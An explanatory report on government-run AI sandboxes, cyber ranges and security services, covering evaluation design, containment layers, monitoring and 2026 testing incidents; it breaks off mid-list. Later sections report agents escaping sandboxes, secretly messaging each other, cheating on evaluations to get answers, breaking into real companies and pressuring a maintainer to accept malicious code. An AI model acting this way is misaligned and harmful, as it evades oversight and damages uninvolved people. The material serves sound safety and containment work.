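# Government-provided sandboxes, testing ranges and security services for AI developers

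## What does it mean for a government to provide AI security as infrastructure?

Government-provided security infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of facilities and services that a state runs or pays for, and that developers use to test AI models safely and protect them from theft. It can include sealed computing environments for dangerous tests, simulated networks for measuring how well a model can hack, and services such as staff background checks or warnings about foreign spies. Infrastructure, like a port, is available to many users on an ongoing basis, so a one-off grant to a single company would not count. The most prominent users would be frontier developers, the companies that train models that are among the most capable at the time.

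Suppose such a company has just trained a new model and wants to know whether it can break into a corporate network. Asking the model questions about hacking would reveal little, because a real break-in requires a sequence of dozens of steps across many machines. Testing the model on another firm's network without permission would be a crime, and testing it on the company's own network would put the company's secrets within the model's reach. The company needs a test network that resembles a real one, holds nothing of value and is isolated from other networks.

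The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a network of this kind called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours for the whole attack, though its research paper on the network, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gives 14 hours for an expert.

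The AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the systems of a company producing sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run, whereas an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

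### The vocabulary of a test

In these tests, the model worked as an AI agent, meaning it pursued a task over many steps by running code and using tools. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a written quiz or the set of ten attempts on The Last Ones.

A red team is a group of people or AI agents that a system's owner authorises to attack it and find its weaknesses. A developer's red team might try to trick the model into giving harmful answers, or it might target the company's servers, offices and employees. In the Mythos Preview test, an agent also attacked a network, but AISI already knew the weaknesses in The Last Ones and wanted to measure how well the agent could attack it.

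A cyber range is a simulated network. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency, describes a replica of an organisation's network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. People used ranges to train security staff and test products long before they put AI agents in them. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which software or an agent can run without reaching real systems. The two terms overlap in ordinary use, and NIST's official glossary uses the word "sandbox" to explain *cyber range*.

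A sandbox isolates whatever is inside it, and a range is one of the things a tester can put there. Some sandboxes contain only a bare computer on which an agent writes code. A range still works if the sandbox around it has a gap, but it is dangerous. AISI disclosed in August 2026 that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had used the internet access their testers had given them to act against real people. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several incidents across the sector.

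Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a finished model costs half a cent or less for about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids almost all of the expense, and can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. This makes it important to establish whether an outside testing facility holds a copy of the weights or sends its queries to the developer's own servers. A facility that holds a copy has to guard it as well as the developer would.

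### Technical and regulatory sandboxes

The EU's AI Act uses "sandbox" in a different sense, to mean "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority" (quoted in Marcelin, 2026, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service). In it, a company can develop, train, validate and test an AI system for a limited time, following a plan and under a regulator's supervision. The idea came from British financial regulation, where it first appeared in 2016.

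Companies enter regulatory sandboxes voluntarily and mostly gain legal certainty. The regulator helps them work out how to comply, and learns how its rules fit real products. Each EU member state has to set up or join at least one sandbox. Spain's opened in 2025 and began with 12 high-risk systems. The AI Act's original deadline for the rest was 2 August 2026. However, the European Commission's *Article 58* page notes that a later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has changed parts of the scheme, including the provision on how the sandboxes operate.

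Nothing in this arrangement seals off a computer. The Act's definition even provides for testing "in real-world conditions" where appropriate, which is exactly the contact that a technical sandbox exists to prevent. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, compare test environments by the boundary each one draws and the evidence each one leaves behind. A regulatory sandbox has a legal and administrative boundary, and it leaves approvals, plans and reports. A cyber range has a network boundary, and it leaves attack traces and recordings of traffic. Singh and colleagues warn against reading participation in a regulatory sandbox as technical validation. (They use "AI sandbox" itself more broadly than most security engineers would, for any bounded and monitored test environment, including a supervised trial in the real world.)

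A regulator could require companies in its regulatory sandbox to run their riskier tests inside a technical sandbox, but a country can have either kind without the other. It could open a regulatory sandbox in every province and still have no technical sandbox for the developer in the opening example to use.

### What a government could supply, and to whom

That developer first needs containment, which means computers with no outside connection or a tightly controlled one, staff or software monitoring each run, and a way to stop it. Containment matters even when nobody is scoring the model, because researchers sometimes only want to see what an agent does without its safeguards or to run code they do not trust.

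Measuring what a model can do takes more than an isolated environment. Someone has to build the simulated network, decide what counts as a step, and judge what a score means for real networks. The same test also has to stay in use long enough to show change. AISI tested seven models released over eighteen months on The Last Ones and a smaller industrial range. With the same computing budget, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (August 2024 version) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Two developers using separate private ranges could not have compared their results this way.

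Protective services need no test of a model at all. They are work that an outside body does to keep a developer safe. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, give several examples that a state could offer:

- red-teaming by government agencies that know how other states attack
- classified intelligence about threats to a particular company
- background checks that go well beyond the usual look at criminal records and past jobs
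- data centres built to military specifications

Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and evaluation to AI laboratories and governments, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. The data centre also belongs partly under containment, because a building secured against spies can also help contain an AI agent.

Developers would want different services depending on their size. Large developers already have security teams and test environments, so they would mainly want what they cannot buy, such as secret intelligence or the legal authority to investigate a job applicant's past in depth. A small developer may have a capable model but no employee who has ever built a testing range, so it could use almost everything the government offers, starting with the basics.

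Academic groups seldom train frontier models. They study models made by others, and a sealed facility would let them run experiments too risky for a university network. Outside evaluators such as Irregular test other organizations' models, and they often struggle to get access because a developer has to trust the place where it sends its weights, or a version of the model with the safeguards switched off. A shared facility, which several parties use and none of them owns alone, would help evaluators mainly by providing a place that both they and developers accept.

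### Testing a model and serving its developer

AISI's work on Mythos Preview closely resembles the opening example, except that the government was asking the question. AISI built the range, ran the attempts and published the results, which Anthropic could read like everyone else. Such an evaluation gives a developer a finding about one model, but not a range for trying out the next version or checking whether a new safeguard works.

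A government that provides AI security as infrastructure gives developers the means to test their own models. The company chooses which model to test and what to test it for, repeats the run when it likes, and keeps the full record. A government that tests models as an overseer could use the same hardware and staff. The two arrangements differ in their terms of use: who decides what to test, who holds the logs, who may publish, and whether a bad result can lead to a penalty.

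Many real arrangements fall somewhere between. AISI tested the two OpenAI models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled, which normally requires the developer's cooperation, and a developer can use such a result to decide how strict its safeguards should be. A government agency that red-teams a company's defences at the company's request provides a service, but its staff also learn where the weak points are.

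One public body can also do both kinds of work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised AISI on its harder ranges, which exist to inform the government. It also runs Cyber Essentials, which helps ordinary organisations protect themselves against common online threats. A budget line for "AI security testing" could pay for either kind of work, so a state might spend heavily on learning about models without offering their developers anything to use.

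### Public goods, club goods and externalities

Three terms from economics help to describe who benefits from such spending and who can be charged for it. The supplier of a public good cannot exclude anyone from using it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published warning about a new way of stealing model weights comes close to being a public good, because every developer can act on it, including those that paid nothing towards it.

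Many people can also use a club good without depleting it, but its supplier can exclude people. A cyber range is a club good while it has spare capacity, because developers can reuse the same simulated network and the operator decides who gets a login. When developers have to queue for machines or expert staff, one developer's use delays another's.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision behind it. If criminals steal a model and use it against a hospital, the hospital bears a loss that the developer's security budget did not account for. A developer that finds and reports a flaw in widely used software creates a benefit of this kind, because it protects other people who use that software.

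### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who is trying to take them. In a 2024 report, RAND sorted attacks into five categories by the people, time and money behind them, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, as the protection a system needs against each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the categories with the rough size of each operation.

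| Level | Attacker the level should stop | People and time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers attacking at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
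| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

The budgets understate what attackers at the two highest levels can do, because these attackers also have state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. Those in the last row also have expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND put insiders in the SL3 row, even though a disgruntled researcher doesn't have a million-dollar budget, because a solid defence against them costs about as much as a defence against a syndicate.

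Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND's example systems have two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND is less confident about stopping more capable attackers. It says that a system at SL1 can "likely" stop amateurs, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations it is meant to withstand. No developer could reach SL5 when RAND wrote, and RAND expected that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

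The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed estimates, and RAND did not offer any of the five levels as a formal standard. The scale also does not specify which level a given model should have. A company can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend the scale to research ideas and techniques, give the example of a developer that protects its weights at SL4 and its ideas at SL2.

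RAND designed the levels to address theft, so a high level does not guarantee that a building can contain a dangerous agent. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) classify a model that tries to smuggle itself out as a kind of insider threat. They expect much of what stops a hostile state to work against such a model too, but their first version contains no measures designed specifically for it.

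## How do sandboxes and cyber ranges for AI agents work?

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to a harness, a program that finds the commands in the text, runs them on a computer and returns the results. The model reads the results and writes its next command, and this repeats until the model finishes the task or uses up its budget. The sandbox encloses the computer that runs the commands and the network around it. The model usually runs on separate, specialised servers that the agent's commands should never reach.

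### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation on The Last Ones begins with a written task. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. Testers can also list the actions that are out of bounds. Such instructions are easy to write and may prevent some misbehaviour, but they work only if the model understands and follows them. The technical layers have to block any forbidden actions it still attempts.

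The agent then starts calling tools. On The Last Ones, it gets a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that includes standard security-testing programs. Some evaluations replace real tools with imitations. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI institutes tested agents for fraud and data leakage using tools that only simulated their effects. An agent that decided to transfer stolen money might see a confirmation, but no bank would receive an order. The institutes accepted some loss of realism to avoid unexpected harm. Imitations would not work in a cyber range, where the agent has to attack working software, so the range depends more heavily on the layers around the agent.

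The commands run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software on the physical computer gives the virtual machine a share of the memory and disk and blocks its access to the rest. This keeps the agent, and any malicious program it downloads, away from the testers' files and from other tests on the same hardware. Many engineers use containers instead, which start faster but share the physical computer's operating system, so one flaw in that system can expose everything on the computer. In March 2026 AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tasks that measures whether agents can break out of containers. If an agent escapes its virtual machine, the damage depends on what it finds on the physical computer, so testers can limit the damage by running only one test on each computer and storing no passwords there.

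A gate controls traffic between the range and the outside world. Testers run it on separate equipment, so an agent that fully controls its own machine still cannot change the gate's rules. The strictest gates block all traffic, while looser ones allow a short list of destinations, such as a local store of software packages that the agent may need. The gate matters most when an agent confuses a real website with a simulated one, which CyberScoop reported happened in a July 2026 test with a misconfigured boundary. Once the gate fails, the agent can reach strangers' computers, and the remaining layers can only limit for how long. Testers disagree about how much internet access a realistic test needs. AISI used to allow access by default in its cyber ranges, but in its *Incident Report* (2026) it committed to having staff justify it each time.

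The harness also needs credentials, meaning passwords or digital keys, to start machines and send queries to the model. If a credential expires within minutes or hours and gives access only to what the current test requires, an agent that finds it can do little with it. Testers can also revoke it early. An agent that found a permanent administrator's key could log in to other systems as if it were a member of staff, which would undo much of the isolation.

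While the test runs, people and software watch the agent's commands and traffic. Live monitoring catches misuse of access that the gate permits, such as an agent using an approved website to message a member of the public. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that on Zero Energy, the harder range of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). People cannot review that much text alone, so software has to read most of it and pass the suspicious parts to a person. General network monitoring is a poor substitute because it usually raises an alarm only after data has begun to leave. AISI made live monitoring one of its conditions for resuming its highest-risk cyber tests in autumn 2026.

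A monitor is little use without a stop control, which ends the run, cuts the network connection and shuts down the machines. The stop control has to work through a separate channel from the agent's. In a robotics example from Singh and colleagues, a software stop command waits behind the robot's other commands in a blocked queue, so it offers no independent protection. A stop program on a machine that the agent controls would have the same weakness. Even a good stop control can't recall a message or file that the agent has already sent.

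The logs record the task, every tool call with its result, and the agent's final answer. The gate and the simulated machines keep their own records. Testers should copy all of these during the run to storage that the agent cannot alter. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Without reliable logs, testers could mistake a score gained by cheating for evidence of a skilled attack, and after an accident they could not establish what the agent had done.

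Finally, the testers clean up by deleting the virtual machines, revoking the credentials and rebuilding the network from a clean copy. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model using progress that another model had already made inside a target system, which saved it time and money. A range that keeps traces of earlier runs therefore gives the next model a head start and makes the scores impossible to compare. Agents with internet access can also leave traces outside the range, including accounts that later agents find and reuse, so searching the range alone may not be enough.

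### Australia's guidance for testing environments

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published advice on these layers on 12 November 2026. *Securing AI testing environments* concerns tests in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with the model's own safeguards reduced or switched off. ASD lists four key actions for organisations that run them:

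- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access
- limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly
- rehearse emergency shutdowns, and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test
- fix weaknesses, and use the lessons of incidents and past evaluations to improve later tests

ASD also warns against relying solely on prompts or built-in model safeguards. Testers often disable those safeguards to measure the most a model can do, leaving only the environment to contain it. ASD therefore defines the harness more broadly than most programmers do, including the controls, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure as well as the program that runs the agent's commands.

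ASD writes mainly for the executives who authorise such tests, and asks them to arrange governance, human oversight and an incident plan. Engineers can build a shutdown switch, but someone needs the authority to use it halfway through an expensive run.

Any developer can read the guidance, but it still has to find the engineers to carry it out.

### Where the model runs

All of these layers surround the agent's commands. The model that writes the commands also has to run somewhere, and where it runs determines who could steal its weights and who could read the test. There are three main arrangements.

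| Where the model runs | Who holds the weights | Who could read the test | How far testers can seal the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers, which testers reach over an interface | The developer | The developer, from the queries it receives | One connection to the developer stays open |
| In a government enclave (a sealed computing facility) that receives a copy | The developer and the government | The government | Completely |
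| On the developer's premises, where evaluators visit | The developer | The developer's staff, if they run the machines | Completely, if the developer builds the seal |

Testing over an interface is the simplest option, and it leaves the model's weights with the developer. However, the agent's work passes through the developer's servers, including descriptions of the range and of every successful attack. The developer could learn the contents of the test this way and train a later model on them. A government might also refuse to send details of a classified network to a private company. The testers have to trust that the servers are running the model they asked for, and they can do only what the developer's hosting allows.

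An assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates that last problem. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, carried it out in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

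A government enclave protects the tester's confidential information but puts the developer's at risk. The range can run with no outside connection, which suits classified tests and very dangerous ones. But the enclave holds a second copy of the weights, and if the developer protects its own copy at RAND's SL4 while the enclave meets only SL3, the model is effectively protected only at SL3. The enclave also needs enough specialised chips to run a frontier model, and usually the developer's own software for running it, which may contain trade secrets.

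When evaluators test a model at the developer's site, no second copy of its weights is needed. They can work next to the people who trained the model, and may see internal versions that the company would never send out. However, the developer has to vet outsiders and let them near confidential research, and the evaluators give up some independence if the company supplies the machines and keeps the logs. Comparing developers is also harder because each site has different equipment. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, worked with 39 experts from laboratories, government and civil society to chart how the risks of outside evaluation vary with the type of access. No arrangement is best for every test; a routine check of a released model, for example, hardly justifies shipping its weights to a government building.

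Confidential computing can reduce some of these drawbacks. It uses processors that keep a program's memory encrypted while the program runs, so the machine's owner cannot read it directly. Before the weights arrive, the processor produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. The developer checks this record and releases the decryption key only if the software is what both sides agreed on. Government staff could then run the model without being able to copy it. The method can also hide a government's test from a developer whose machines run it.

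RAND's 2024 report on model weights recommended confidential computing as one of several protections. Both sides still have to trust the chipmaker, and researchers have broken such protections in laboratories. Some of these attacks involved tampering with the hardware, which an enclave's host can always access. Confidential computing also does not contain an agent, because encrypting memory has no effect on the commands a model sends out.

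### Building a range

Once the containment is in place, someone has to build a network for the agent to attack. The Last Ones has about 20 hosts (computers and servers) on four subnets, sections of a network with restricted traffic between them. AISI built it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company that bases its ranges on attack methods its staff have used in authorised tests of real clients.

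The designer of such a range starts from the agent's target, such as a database, and works backwards. The designer puts the target on a subnet that the agent cannot reach from its starting point, and plants a weakness at each boundary on the way, such as a badly stored password or a program with a known flaw. Each step gives the agent something it needs for the next one. The result is a known route, which in The Last Ones has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The agent has to explore the network, break into machines, steal credentials, move between subnets and work out how an unfamiliar program functions.

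Many ranges also have simulated users, which are scripts that log in, open files and answer email. They make a network look as if people use it, and they let testers study deception without exposing a real person to it. Ranges for AI agents often don't have them. Zorz lists the lack of real users and of old, half-forgotten systems among the differences between Zero Energy and an ordinary company network.

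A known route guarantees that the test has a solution and lets testers measure partial progress. It also makes the test easier than reality, where an attacker can't be sure that a way in exists. A single route is also a poor measure of progress when an agent finds a different one. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses attack trees, branching diagrams that record what an attacker must have done before each step becomes possible, so testers can give credit for more than one path.

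Zero Energy has no planted route. It consists of three separately administered sections, for corporate, management and research systems, and its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. The agent starts without a password and has to gain administrative control of the research section. Another Irregular test, FrontierCyber, goes further by using real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the "elite" group. These tests come closer to real attacks, but an agent's failures are harder to interpret because, unlike The Last Ones, a network without a planted weakness may contain nothing for the agent to find.

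Mistakes in building a range can change a result as much as the model's ability does. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine, without first breaking into the outer hosts as AISI had intended. Containment can also make a range less realistic. AISI had to switch off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines.

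### Scoring, and the latest results on The Last Ones

Testers usually report two figures for a range like The Last Ones: the average number of steps completed, which shows progress even when no attempt succeeds, and the number of complete solves, which shows whether a model can complete an attack. In results that UK AISI and CAISI last updated on 12 August 2026, the most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two solved the range in seven and six of ten attempts. Kimi K3 averaged step 17 and solved it once. GLM-5.2, which in June had been the strongest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on cyber tasks, averaged step 11. By 12 August, four months after a model first solved the range, four publicly released models with closed weights had solved it.

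Agents make different choices each time, so a single success or failure is weak evidence of what they can do, and even ten attempts leave a lot of doubt. A model that succeeds in seven of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, using the standard 95% confidence interval. For one success in ten, the range is from under 1% to about 45%. A difference between seven successes and six could therefore easily be luck, but a difference between seven and one is unlikely to be. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which puts its true success rate on that network above roughly 74% at the same confidence level.

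A score also depends on how many tokens the agent may use. AISI and CAISI allow 100 million for each attempt on The Last Ones. AISI has found that raising such limits changes a model's measured ability, so scores with different limits are not directly comparable. Scores go out of date quickly, so developers have to test repeatedly to know what their models can do. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the version it had tested in April.

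The computing costs of another test are modest. A typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Paying specialists to design a network, check it and replace it when models have mastered it probably costs more. This favours sharing ranges, because a second developer can use a finished one for little more than the cost of its own runs.

The results cover only attacks that no human defenders try to stop. Zero Energy has automated protection, but nobody responds to its alarms, and The Last Ones has no automated protection. RAND's researchers have called for tests with active defenders. A human security team might shut out an agent within minutes or might fail to notice it for weeks, and tests on these two ranges can't show which would happen.

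### The taxonomy of AI sandboxes

In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh and colleagues also offer a way to judge what a test environment can establish. They describe any sandbox as a set of eight parts:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

For a cyber range, U is the model under test, E is the simulated network, and B is the boundary formed by the virtual machines and the gate. C is the set of conditions testers can vary, M is the monitors, I is the means of intervention, such as the stop control, and A is the preserved records. R is the risk that remains despite all the controls. A range with poor records can be much less valuable than one with an identical network and good records.

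The paper sorts sandboxes into five overlapping types, each with a typical failure:

- **Simulation-based** sandboxes imitate the physical world for robots or vehicles. They fail when people assume that the results will carry over to reality.
- **Digital twins** are models linked to a real machine or factory by a flow of data. The link gives attackers another way in.
- **Adversarial** sandboxes, including cyber ranges, allow attacks under controlled conditions. They fail when the simulated attacker is too limited or the target too simple.
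- **Regulatory** sandboxes provide supervision, which people can mistake for technical approval.
- **Agent-based** sandboxes let software agents use tools and websites over many steps. They fail when they leave out the legal, privacy or security consequences of an action.

The Last Ones belongs to both the adversarial and the agent-based types. Singh and colleagues add a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about the real world can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. A range with excellent records but no defenders can therefore support a firm claim about undefended networks, but only a weak one about defended networks, however many times it is run.

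The threat model covers two dangers. An agent or an attack can escape the boundary and do harm outside it, and someone can corrupt the test environment or the evidence it produces. Most discussion of sandboxes concerns escape, but a facility that prevents escape still fails if nobody can trust its results.

### Why sharing makes both dangers worse

A tenant is one of the organisations sharing a facility. Leakage between tenants happens when one can reach another's data, which in a facility for frontier developers could include unreleased models and details of their weaknesses. A failure to separate two projects in a private test environment exposes a company's data to its own staff, but in a shared facility it exposes the data to a competitor, or to a spy who has broken into the tenant with the weakest security.

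Such gaps arise easily, as AISI found on its own research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (2026) describes a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. A frontier model found the chain for less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. An operator can search for gaps as cheaply as an intruder can, but it needs to search first and repeat the search after every change to the system.

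A sandbox can leak information without being breached. In another experiment, published in April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on the same platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. In a shared facility, such clues could reveal which competitor had been testing, and when.

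When many parties share a facility, there are also more who could compromise the test evidence. An agent might alter its own logs, or find the answer file instead of solving the task. A developer might tune its model to a test it has seen before, and a rival with access to the scoring software might change another developer's result. Shared components also allow one attack to affect everyone. If an intruder corrupts the master copy that the operator uses to rebuild every range, every developer's later results become suspect.

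The usual defences are digitally signed records, storage that allows additions but not changes, and copies held by more than one party. But checking a result means reading detailed logs, which contain the secrets that separation is supposed to protect. A facility could let a small team of cleared reviewers read everything, but each developer would have to trust that team as much as its own staff.

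An operator can also give each tenant its own machines, keys and administrators. This removes most of the ways information could leak between tenants, but it also loses much of the saving from shared hardware. The tenants can still share the design of the ranges, the scoring software and the experience of the people who run them, none of which need contain any developer's secrets.

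## What do the 2026 testing incidents show about private and government test environments?

During 2026, AI agents using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acted against real computer systems unrelated to the cybersecurity tests they were taking. OpenAI ran one of the test environments, the testing firm Irregular supplied several, and AISI ran another. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* separates the early disclosures by cause, since each cause calls for a different remedy. Only OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier between their sandbox and the internet. Irregular left an internet connection open by mistake, and AISI opened one deliberately.

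| Whose models | Who supplied the environment | Cause | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (mainly an internal research model) | OpenAI | Escape | Unintended internet access from May; disclosed 21 July |
| Anthropic (four Claude models) | Irregular | Misconfiguration | First case in January; disclosed 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Misconfiguration | Disclosed 4 August |
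| Meta (Muse Spark 1.1) | Irregular | Misconfiguration | Disclosed in early August |
| Google (Gemini) | Irregular | Misconfiguration | May; confirmed in September |
| Anthropic (Mythos 5) and OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol) | AISI | Internet access granted on purpose | 25 to 28 July; disclosed 4 August |

### The escape at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. In its first disclosure, OpenAI described the setting as "a highly isolated environment". The agents had no internet connection, but they could install software packages from an internal server that fetched them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws in the server's software and used them to make the server send the agents' own requests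 to the internet.

The problem began in May, before the test, when agents in OpenAI's training runs started leaving notes for one another on the package server. On 26 May, one of them reached the internet through it. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the server in early July did not know about the notes. Staff rebuilt the server and cybersecurity tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents could again leave notes for one another and reach the internet. Over the next few days, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended connection.

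OpenAI traced much of the activity to tasks that may have had no solution. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also run the test without the software it uses elsewhere to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. That software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI now requires it for every tool-using evaluation of a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour alongside OpenAI's report.

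### One supplier and four developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs. Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems in six of them, which Anthropic grouped into three incidents. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, after finding transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

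Irregular built the environment in all four cases. Claude's prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and neither company knew about it until late July. The first disclosure covered three affected organisations. Anthropic could initially reach only two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

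Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one of the scenarios, in which its engineers had invented a name for the target company without realising that it matched a real internet domain. Most agents stayed inside the simulation, but a few targeted the real site. In Anthropic's runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login credentials there and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

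OpenAI and Meta used the same supplier, Irregular. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real site with the same name as a fictional target, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this a few days later. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another organisation's systems after Irregular inadvertently gave the model internet access. In a letter, US Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) then questioned Meta's containment, live monitoring and process for approving tests with reduced safeguards.

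Google's case became public last. Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May during a test by Irregular. Google confirmed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal first reported it.

Irregular says its customers' disclosures all concern the same underlying issue. However, Anthropic's first three incidents arose in three different scenarios, so the unlucky company name can explain only one of them, while the open connection was present in all three.

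A shared supplier can therefore spread one mistake to several developers, and each might struggle to find it alone. Irregular says problems occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and they usually started hundreds of turns into a run. But the supplier can also pass on a warning quickly. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

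AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, with the developers' filters against malicious hacking switched off. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

AISI found that between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

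The breakdown by model combines AISI's figures with the count of nine Mythos 5 runs in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026):

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

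With so few runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 in this test could be from about 10% to 36%, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from under 1% to about 15%. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in fifty if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that another company's agent had left in public view. The table is good evidence that Mythos 5 behaved worse in this test, but weak evidence of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere.

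AISI named four causes:

- The agents were persistent, and kept looking for a way through when the intended route failed.
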